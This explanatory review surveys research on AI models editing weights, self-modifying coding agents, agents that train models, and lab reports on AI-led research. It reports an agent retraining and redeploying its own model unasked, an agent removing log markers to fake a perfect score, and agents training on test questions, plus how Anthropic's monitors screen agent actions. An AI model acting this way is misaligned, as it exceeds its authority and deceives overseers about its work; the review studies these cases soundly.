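Under the first version of the rules, the model had two sessions on its own weights. In one, it could use up to 16,384 tokens per answer, so tests were slow. It found an edit that helped on ten looping problems but not on a broader set of thirty, and withdrew it. The other session limited answers to 4,096 tokens, which left time for more tests. At the start of that session, 80.5% of answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of the finished ones were right. The model wrote that its reasoning was sound but too long.

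The model compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers and edited layers 56 and 48, where the difference was large. These edits mostly did harm in tests. The model then guessed that the problem began earlier in the network and removed 5% of the direction from the two output matrices of layer 8. This edit did better than the unedited weights in all three of its tests, and the model submitted it.

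Fan and colleagues had fixed the final evaluation in advance: 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. A gain that large would occur about 4% of the time if the edit did nothing, so this is fairly weak evidence of a small improvement.

### Eight sessions with a final check

The second version of the rules produced stronger evidence. The framework now reserved some practice problems that the session could not use. Once the model settled on an edit, the framework tested it on 256 of these problems and showed the model the result. The model then chose whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

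| Session | Edit | Gain in the final check | Accuracy on the 490 unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Added 3 to the time-step bias in 7 layers | 2.5 points | 57.8% |
| 2 | Subtracted a direction in layer 63, with α = 5 | 6.6 points | 61.3% |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | – | – |
| 5 and 6 | Withdrawn after the check | 0.2 points | – |
| 8 | Added 0.5 to the time-step bias in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 63.8% |

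The gains of 4.0 points in session 2 and 6.6 points in session 8 are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain in session 1 is not statistically significant. According to the model, raising the time-step bias makes some of its layers forget earlier text faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

Both successful edits worked largely by helping the model finish its answers within the token limit. Without an edit, 33.6% of answers ran out of tokens. That fell to 28.8% with the edit from session 2 and to 26.1% with the edit from session 8. Developers could probably recover some of the unfinished answers by raising the token limit instead, but each long answer would then take more computing time.

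Fan and colleagues emphasise that the model in use "only gets better" over the eight sessions. That describes the scores correctly, but it makes the process sound more cumulative than it was, because every session started from the original weights and differed only in its random seed. Three unequal scores from independent sessions come out in rising order by chance one time in six.

The final check was also only a rough guide, since the edits from sessions 1 and 8 scored the same on it. The paper reports eight sessions under these rules, and two more under an earlier version of the rules ended without an edit. In total, two of the ten sessions produced a clear improvement.

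### Repairing a damaged copy

A session on a healthy model can fail because no useful edit exists. To rule that out, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random numbers that varied 200 times as much as the matrix's normal weights. The damaged copy solved none of the test problems. The undamaged model ran the repair session with no information about the damage except that some of the copy's values were corrupt.

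After several failed edits, the model divided the largest weight in each output matrix it examined by that matrix's typical weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than 162 in the others. The model then wrote a rule that capped every weight at 15 times the typical size, and applied it to the damaged matrix and to 19 healthy ones that it also suspected.

| Version | Accuracy on 200 unseen problems |
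|---|---|
| Undamaged model | 58.5% |
| Damaged copy | 0% |
| Copy with the model's full repair | 33.0% |
| Copy with only the damaged matrix repaired | 55.0% |

The model found the fault, but it also edited undamaged matrices, which undid much of the benefit. The repair also worked on tasks that were not used in the session. On six sets of problems with images, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

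This is good evidence that the model can diagnose a fault from measurements it chose itself. But the fault was easy to spot. Noise 60 times the normal spread barely affected accuracy, so only an extreme fault broke the model, and a short script looking for outliers would have found it too. The experiment also tests whether a healthy model can repair a broken copy, which is easier than a broken model repairing itself.

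### What happened with smaller models?

Fan and colleagues gave three smaller Qwen3.5 models the same tasks and tools.

| Model size | Edit to its own weights | Damaged copy after the session | Undamaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | None | 0% | 9.0% |
| 4 billion | Withdrawn | 0% | 41.0% |
| 9 billion | Accuracy fell from 47.5% to 0% | 0% | 47.5% |
| 27 billion | Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3% | 33.0% | 58.5% |

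The smallest model changed none of its weights. About 90% of its code failed, and its output described it as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights and tried other edits that were also guesses. In all 17 of its paired tests, the edited version solved none of the problems, while the original solved 40–50%. The model still kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end.

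The 9-billion-weight model tested its edits only on problems it had already got wrong, so the tests couldn't show whether the edits harmed its performance on problems it had got right. It assessed its changes as harmful or ineffective but still submitted them.

The models differed mainly in how well they ran and used experiments. All four started with the same visible problem, answers that ran out of tokens, but only the largest chose its next steps based on its test results. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale.

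That conclusion rests on very little data, because each smaller model had only one complete session per task. The largest model also had an extra attempt. It withdrew its edit when it had the same token limit as the others, and succeeded in the session with a lower limit. The comparison also can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, because the models had been through both.

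### How far does this go towards self-improvement?

| Case | What changes | Who selects it | Does it last? | Alters later learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra edits Qwen | Another model's weights | Astra | Yes | Not tested |
| The 27-billion-weight model edits itself | Its weights | The model, after tests that people designed | Yes, if people deploy the edited version | Not tested |

In the second case, the model diagnosed the problem, chose which weights to change and by how much, and decided whether to keep the change. This is self-modification in a fuller sense than SEAL's updates, which an optimizer computes.

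This kind of weight editing isn't recursive self-improvement, which would require the edited model to be better at making further edits. During a session, the copy of the model that does the reasoning keeps its original weights, and the edit affects only the test runs. Fan and colleagues did not have an edited model run its own session, and they leave that experiment for future work.

People also supplied the goal, the problems, the answer key and the final check. They told the model to look at its unfinished answers, compare versions on the same problems, and submit nothing if no edit helped. The results cover one family of models and one kind of task, and they don't show what the model would do with a fault that no answer key could reveal.

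Fan and colleagues note that each edit is a short program, so people can read it and undo it. They recommend that a person approve every self-edited model before anyone uses it.

### Could a person have made the same edits?

Takehi and colleagues describe Astra's skill with weights as "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". Goedecke (2026) disagrees in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*. A competent researcher would also write looping and normal texts, compare the hidden states, find the weights responsible for the looping and trim them. Existing tools do something similar.

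Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) support much of this in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*. They show that the edit is a special case of activation steering, an established technique that pushes hidden states along a chosen direction. The prompt had also mentioned looping as a possible problem. They do credit Astra with choosing to use short texts written for the purpose, which gave a substantially more effective direction than Qwen's real answers did.

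Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, adds that the experiments used different techniques. In one, Astra read a small network's raw weights without any tools and named the game the network had been trained to play. In the other, it wrote Python programs to fix Qwen, and did not find the loop just by looking at millions of numbers.

These points also apply to Fan and colleagues' work. Their model measured its hidden states with code, had a helper function for removing directions, and knew from the start that many answers ran out of tokens. But a model can modify itself if it can do to itself what a competent researcher could do to it, even without superhuman skill. Goedecke's argument is stronger against the claim that direct editing will replace training, because he expects AI to help research mainly by improving training.

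### Could a simpler program do it?

Barry noticed that Astra had spent most of its 8-hour search on a standard optimisation problem. Every edited column changes by some multiple of u. If v holds those multiples and h is the activity of the columns at some token, the edit moves the hidden state along u by v · h. The ideal v makes v · h strongly negative on looping tokens and close to 0 on productive ones, while changing as few columns as possible. A linear program can find it by minimising the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, subject to those limits on v · h.

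Suppose two columns have activity (2, 1) on a looping token and (0, 1) on a productive one. The best way to push the looping token by −1 without affecting the productive one is v = (−0.5, 0). The second column stays the same because changing it would disturb productive reasoning.

| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% |
| Linear program with Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% |
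| Linear program with a direction found by a script | 16,271 | 47.8% |

Each solution took about a minute. The linear program found the edit in the last row without a language model, but Barry already knew which two layers to change and what form the edit should take. The program therefore replaces Astra's search for the edit but not its diagnosis.

It could probably replace part of the search in Fan and colleagues' sessions too, because several of their edits also work along one direction. The best edit, from session 8, adds 0.5 to the same kind of setting in 48 layers. Once someone thinks of changing that setting, finding a good value should take only a few trials.

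### Would ordinary training work better?

*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) added a comparison that Takehi and colleagues had left out. Syed had Qwen3.5-0.8B answer practice problems with thinking mode off, kept the correct answers and put them into the thinking format. A program then found the weights with the largest gradients on these answers and trained only those weights.

Changing 140 weights raised the MATH-500 score from 15.4% to 39.0%, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Astra's edit reached about 19% under the same conditions. For an edit of 1,398 weights, 50 training examples were enough, and training took about two minutes.

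Syed also trained weights at random positions. With 1,398 trained weights, the model scored only 16.3%. With 139,750, roughly the size of Astra's 131,072-weight edit, it scored 43.4%. So an edit of that size, though it changes a tiny fraction of the model, is more than enough to stop the loops, even when the weights are chosen at random.

With the original limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit came out ahead.

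| Edit | MATH-500, 32,768 tokens | Answers that hit the limit | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 52.1% | 32.0% | 21,966 |
| Syed's edit of 1,398 weights | 45.7% | 11.5% | 6,861 |
| Astra's edit plus a larger one of Syed's at half strength | 62.2% | 8.2% | 11,523 |

Syed's edits make the model stop early, while Astra's lets it reason for longer. Among the answers the model finished, 76.8% were right with Astra's edit and 52.2% with the edit of 1,398 weights. Part of that difference may arise because the model runs out of tokens on the hardest problems. But the combined edit did much better than either alone, so Astra seems to have found something that gradient training had not. Syed used the test itself to choose the half strength from three options, but a quarter strength also reached 59.8%.

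Turning thinking mode off is an even simpler remedy for the loops, and the unedited model then scores 41.0%, according to Syed. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites another run in which it scored 44–52% under the same token limit as Astra's edit. The rise from 7.9% to 48.1% is real, but it starts from a setting in which the model barely works. Astra's edit on its own offers little or no gain over the model's default setting.

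This criticism applies less strongly to Fan and colleagues, because their model scored 57.2% before any edit, so its thinking mode already worked. But they don't compare its edits with gradient training, random edits of the same size, or turning thinking mode off. Their results therefore show that a model can improve itself without training, but not that this is a better way to improve it.

### How strong is the rest of the evidence?

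Maier divides Takehi and colleagues' eight experiments by how much testing supports them. The better-supported ones include the Qwen edit and an edit to a simulated car's controller. The controller had failed in all 256 attempts, and after one edit to 3.5% of its weights it succeeded in all 1,024. In the less-supported group, Astra named the right game for four small networks and picked out the flattering chatbot in each of three pairs of models. Guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight.

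Even the Qwen result comes from only one run for each budget of forward passes, so a second run with 50 passes might have gone much better or worse. More passes also did not always help. With 25 passes, Astra raised the MATH-500 score to only 14.1%, and its edit did worse on IFEval than its 10-pass edit (39.9% versus 49.0%). Syed cites a later study by Hu and colleagues that covers 16 editing runs, one of which gained 29.45 points on MATH-500 by changing 1,023 weights.

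Fan and colleagues' main result is less vulnerable to this objection because they report all eight sessions, including the failures, and chose the final test in advance. But their comparison of model sizes has the same weakness as the Qwen experiment because it uses one session per size and task.

### Edits that match fine-tuning

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) tested direct editing on new tasks instead of a known fault. They gave four leading models 16 examples of a task, such as translating English words into French, and asked them to edit Qwen2.5-0.5B so that it could do the task with no examples in the prompt. The unedited model scored almost 0% without examples and 89.3% with the 16 examples in its prompt. Four kinds of fine-tuning on the same examples produced scores between 86.5% and 88.2%.

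| Editor | Finished runs | All runs | Using only the 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.5% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0% | 87.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 92.6% | 81.0% |

The finished edits matched fine-tuning, partly because the editors already knew the tasks. Many wrote extra examples of their own, which sometimes covered nearly all the hidden test words. The last column shows what happened when Skianis and Likas ruled that out. Only Gemini stayed close to fine-tuning. (Fable's score in that column comes from one split of the data instead of three.)

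Many of the edits put the effect of a prompt into the weights. The editor measured how the 16 examples shifted the hidden state, which gave it a vector, v, that tells the network which task to do. It then rewrote a few units that had been nearly inactive, so that they would recognise the format of the test prompt and add v. If k · x measures how well the hidden state x matches that format, such a unit adds about

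(k · x)² × v

A perfect match of 1 adds all of v, and a weak match of 0.1 adds only 1% of it, so ordinary text is hardly affected. Dherin and colleagues had shown that a prompt is equivalent to a weight change, although the stored weights stay the same. Here the editors made a lasting change to the weights with a similar effect.

The units depend on the prompt's format, so most of the skill disappeared when the wording changed. The model that Fable edited scored 13% with a question-and-answer format. It would have scored 89% with examples in the prompt and 48% after one kind of fine-tuning. When Astra was told that its edits would be tested on four wordings, and was shown all four, its average score across them rose from 32% to 78%.

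Large edits could also seriously damage a model. After one edit, a 14-billion-weight model scored 99% on the edit's target task, but its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 4.8 to over 10,000. None of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 weights raised perplexity by more than 5%.

Models used as editors also need monitoring, because they may find the test questions. An open-weight model that Skianis and Likas also tried as an editor read the task files and reconstructed the test questions, so they discarded that run. The editor in Fan and colleagues' first sessions could have done the same, but they checked all 573 pieces of code from the sessions they analysed and found no use of test problems or original weight files. They closed off the Python session in later runs.

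Developers may be able to make networks easier to edit. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) ran more than 2,600 editing sessions in which language models corrected or relabelled image classifiers. They had trained some of the classifiers with practice edits of the kind that language models tend to make. On one task, correcting confusions between two classes of object, this training raised Astra's score from 0.46 to 0.79 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 0.44 to 0.74. In four of the nine settings, ordinary networks were already easy to edit and the extra training made little difference.

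## Do AI agents change the models they run on, or how the next ones are trained?

Models have edited their own weights in sessions that researchers set up for that purpose. Agents also do ordinary software work on systems that may include the model they run on.

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 paper from the AI security company Irregular, describes an agent that retrained the model it ran on without being told to. Irregular ran two copies of one open-weights model, one powering a coding agent and the other powering an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded from the same stored weights.

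The application translated plain requests into "kelp", a query language that the researchers had made up. If a user asked for a new column containing each rating minus 1.09, for example, the application had to write a kelp command that named the table and gave the formula for the column.

At first the application got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They didn't mention training, weights or deployment. But the agent had access to everything it would need: the application's code, evaluation tools, training software, the weights, and a way to deploy a new model.

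The agent traced the problem to the shared model, fine-tuned it, and replaced the old version. From then on, the application and every new instance of the coding agent ran on the new weights.

Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they completed the whole update less reliably. Agents were more likely to propose it when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application itself. This pattern suggests that they proposed fine-tuning as a way to fix the problem, and that changing themselves was a side effect.

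It was still self-modification, because the agent selected a lasting change to a system it was part of. It went further than SEAL in one respect, because the agent also decided that the model should be trained at all. In SEAL, a fixed program trains the model on whatever the model writes. The retraining also had unintended effects on the model's behaviour, which reached every service and agent that used the model.

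Irregular points out that training a model and deploying one can each be legitimate engineering, but together they produce a lasting change that nobody separately approved. It recommends controls on whether an agent may modify the model at all, and on how people evaluate and approve the result.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In most research on self-modifying agents, the agent rewrites its scaffold (the code, prompts and tools around the model) but doesn't change the model's weights. Ren and colleagues note that scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to reverse than weight changes. They can also be more dependable than saved notes, because a note works only if the model reads and follows it, while new code takes effect whenever the program runs.

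*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an agent that edited its own code and raised its score from 17% to 53% on part of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports.

Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine in the same year. Its name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it accepts a rewrite on the basis of tests instead of a proof. It keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains one simple coding agent, and repeats four steps:

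1. The program picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. A language model reads the log of a task that the agent failed and suggests an improvement.
3. The agent makes the improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the copy on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had started to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

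When the original agent wrote all the rewrites, the score on SWE-bench reached about 39%, so improving the rewriter seems to have helped. The archive mattered more, since the score reached only about 23% when the program always built on the latest agent. A single run took around two weeks, so it was hard to repeat the comparison often enough to be sure how large these differences are.

The method assumes that agents that are better at coding are also better at improving code. Wenyi Wang and colleagues found in late 2025, when they built a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that this isn't always true. Suppose agent A and its descendants all score about 40%, while agent B scores 35% but its descendants score 46%. Choosing by score favours A, even though B's descendants score higher. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore estimates an agent's promise from its descendants' scores.

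Outside coding, the link between doing a task and improving the agent is weaker still. A program that gets better at grading mathematics doesn't necessarily get better at rewriting itself. For this reason, *Hyperagents* (2026), which builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine, makes the part that does the rewriting editable. The agents added a persistent memory and a way to track their performance, and these additions also helped with kinds of task on which the agents had not developed. Meta-Harness, another system from 2026, lets the agent that proposes changes read full records of earlier runs, which led to more improvement than showing it only the scores.

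None of these systems can change the language model it calls. This is a serious limit because newer models score well above 50% on SWE-bench Verified even with very simple code around them. People also choose the tasks and write the scoring program.

Keeping the scoring program out of agents' reach makes it harder for them to cheat. Zhang and colleagues asked one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. The scoring program detected false reports by looking for special markers in the agent's logs. One agent got a perfect score without solving the problem by removing the markers, which it had been told to leave alone.

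### Agents that train other models

An agent can also change how a different model is trained. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a small program called autoresearch. In it, an agent edits the training script for a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and measures the model's loss on text it wasn't trained on. The agent keeps the edit if the loss has fallen and undoes it otherwise.

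The agent can change the network's design, the optimizer and the settings, so it is revising a learning procedure in the full sense. Karpathy fixed the measure of success and the time limit. In about two days, the agent found roughly 20 changes that together cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The model the agent runs on did not change.

In ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun says that efforts like Karpathy's have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. An 11% saving fits that description, but Karpathy had already tuned the script himself, so the agent found improvements that an expert had missed.

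doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that intervenes during a training run instead of between runs. It reads the network's internal state, diagnoses what the network is failing to learn, and changes the data, objective, update rule or architecture while training continues. The agent also builds the tools it needs for this. The company tried the method on nanochat, Karpathy's open-source code for training small chatbots.

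PostTrainBench tests agents on a larger part of the job. An agent gets a small pretrained model, a target benchmark, one H100 processor and 10 hours, and has to post-train the model itself. In the first paper on the benchmark, from March 2026, Ben Rank and colleagues reported that the models the best agent trained averaged 23.2%, while the versions post-trained by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%.

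That comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because the developers had far more time and computing power, but also unfair to the developers, because they were building general assistants while the agents could train for a single test. On one test of using software tools, a Google model trained by an agent scored 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a model that someone else had already post-trained.

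The agents in that paper are several generations behind the current ones, so its scores are better read as a minimum. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI models independently, conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities involved are also becoming harder to measure. But doing a well-defined training job is only part of AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen's early answer, based on a newer test called InnovationEval, is "No".

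### What laboratories report about their own work

Agents already contribute to the training of commercial models. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that runs on Gemini models, had found a way to make one of the calculations used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervised, according to ABC News.

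A Chinese technology site gives the method in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026):

1. Anthropic sampled its internal records from July, including Slack messages, and compiled about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models.
2. It organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, of which 378 were the most specific.
3. Claude investigated how each kind of task gets done and how much of it AI does.
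4. A separate Claude model rated the automation on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement.

The 26% was at AL4, and none of the work was at AL5. More than 90% of the work was at or above the level where AI collaborates with people.

The obvious weakness is that Claude rated itself. The scale may also make progress look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a moderate improvement could have raised them all to AL4 by August. The figure also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead.

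METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, these figures mean that AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its previous level. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, staffing and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

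The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the same problem across the industry, where the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations regular access, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

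OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern", according to ABC News. The system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

### Is building a successor self-modification?

Anthropic writes that AI systems are "increasingly being used to build the next version of themselves". This is literally true only if the next Claude is the same system as the current one.

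Helping to train a successor arguably isn't self-modification. When Claude writes code for training its successor, its own weights stay the same. Developers can run the two models side by side, and can delete either without affecting the other. Astra's edits to Qwen also changed a separate model, so they didn't count as self-modification either.

AI agents that change how the next models are trained can be said to modify themselves if we treat the whole line of models as the system. Ren and colleagues trace this idea to John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing automata, in which a machine builds others from a description that it can copy and vary. They also trace it to I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s about machines that design more capable successors. Schmidhuber's first self-referential learning methods, from 1987, also produced modified descendants.

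The "yes" side also argues that a strict "no" excludes too much. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits a copy of its code. Irregular's agent was still running on the old weights when it installed the new ones, and the Qwen model that edited itself kept its original weights for the whole session. If only a change to the running copy counts, none of these systems modified itself, and it would be hard to find a system that did.

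What the new version inherits seems a better guide. In all three of those cases, the new version starts as a copy of the old one, with a particular change. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights. It may inherit training code, data and some text that its predecessor wrote, but so could a competitor's model, so it makes more sense to say that the earlier model helped build another model. The case for self-modification is much stronger if the successor starts from the earlier model's weights, as it often does when developers only repeat the post-training.

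Even when the weights start from scratch, the laboratory, with its staff, models, code and computers, is a larger system that modifies itself. But laboratories did that before they had language models, so their self-modification becomes informative about AI only as models take over more of the decisions.

| Case | What changes | Who selects it | Does it last? | Alters later learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
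| Irregular's coding agent | Weights of the shared model | The agent | Yes | Possibly, since later agents run on the new weights |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The agent, then fixed tests | Yes | Yes, through later rewrites |
| Karpathy's autoresearch | Another model's training script | The agent, then a fixed test | Yes | Yes, for the other model |
| Claude-led research | The next model and its training | Claude and Anthropic's staff | Yes | Yes, for later models |

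Recursive improvement can happen whether or not successive models count as one system, as long as each is better than the last at building the next. ABC News reports that some companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement as recursive improvement, while others count only a fully autonomous process. Thickstun points out that under the broader definition it has been going on for years, because developers have used one generation of models to write code for the next. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) finds that systems have, in limited settings, improved how they produce later updates, but that no study has established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

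People still set the research goals, allocate computing power, and decide which models to train and release. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". OpenAI has also said that rapid recursive self-improvement isn't necessarily something to pursue.

Oversight already relies heavily on software. According to IT之家, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them. A second monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and roughly 50 of those go to a person for review. Engineers also see the work of the agents they direct, but no one could read more than a small fraction of what the agents do.

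AI models may also take over the choice of what to try next. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) describes the risk that models will make more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take, as AI moves from collaborating to leading. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal test that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026.

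## How much of this ability comes from self-supervised pretraining?

The models that edited or retrained themselves had been through both pretraining and post-training, and people had given them tools. A successful session depends on at least three things, which probably have different sources.

| Ingredient | Example from the sessions of Fan and colleagues | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how networks work | Predicting what a larger time-step bias will do | Pretraining |
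| Skill at pursuing a long task | Testing an edit, dropping it and trying an earlier layer | Post-training, building on pretraining |
| Access to weights and computing | A Python session and 20 forward passes | People |

The first row, on knowledge of neural networks, is an inference. Papers, textbooks and code about neural networks are common in pretraining text, and post-training uses far less text, but nobody has measured how much of this knowledge each stage supplies. The third ingredient is access to the model's weight file. The same model could not edit itself without that access, but the access is not an ability of the model.

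The second row is the hardest to settle because it depends on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only brings out those the model learned in pretraining.

### Counting what a model can do in many tries

A base model has had only pretraining. If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's good answers more frequent, the base model should produce the same answers given enough tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries.

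Suppose a test has two problems, and reinforcement learning makes a model much better at the first but stops it from ever solving the second.

| Model | Success per try, problem 1 | Success per try, problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, coding and image-based problems. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version did. In another training run, the share of training problems solved in one try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

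With enough tries, a model can also guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school maths problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 tries.

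This is good evidence that much of the improvement on short problems comes from reliability. But reliability matters more in a long task. If a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, the model will finish the task about once in a million attempts. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will finish about 36% of the time. Reinforcement learning could therefore give a model a long-task skill that its base version lacks in practice, even if the training taught it no new steps.

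### Longer training runs

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that it does. A model trained with their method, ProRL, solved some problems that the base model had failed despite extensive sampling.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives a clearer example. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none of 100 synthetic puzzles in 128 tries each, which puts its average success rate below about 0.02% per try. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved them all. The result shows that reinforcement learning can add a practical ability, but not how much pretraining contributed, because the starting model had already been through post-training.

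### Rewards from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that were uninformative or plainly wrong.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Rewards assigned by coin toss can't teach a model mathematics, so the model must have been close to this performance already. Shao and colleagues point to its tendency to write solutions as Python code, without running it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, the extra code would explain only about 8 points of the 21-point gain.

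In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, but a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. Clipping therefore holds back rare behaviour more than common behaviour, whatever the rewards are.

Other researchers suspect that the gains from random rewards come from memorisation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems after reading the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards push the model to retrieve stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead attributes the effect to how training changes the randomness of a model's outputs, and uses training data that its researchers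 believe Qwen had not seen. Random rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models in the original experiments, so the effect depends heavily on what a model learned earlier.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to study what a model learns before reinforcement learning. They took versions of one OLMo-2 model saved at different points in its next-word training and gave each the same reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic problems. In the version saved after 34 billion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. In the version saved after 3,896 billion, correct rewards raised it by 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Shortly after the developers switched to a more selective mix of text, a stage called mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points on average.

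Random rewards produced the large improvement in only four of eight runs, and at some later points they lowered accuracy. The results with correct rewards are more useful here. Two versions of the model started at 3.5% accuracy, but the same training raised one to 8.5% and the other to 55% in their best runs. Next-word training had prepared the second version to learn arithmetic, which its initial score didn't show.

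### Experiments with known training data

With most language models, outsiders can't check whether a supposedly new skill was already in the pretraining data. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoided this problem by pretraining a small model on an invented system of rules for rewriting strings of letters. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". The pretraining data contained long chains of single rewrites. In the reinforcement learning phase, the model had to reduce a string to one letter within 256 tokens, and the hardest strings needed more single rewrites than would fit in that limit.

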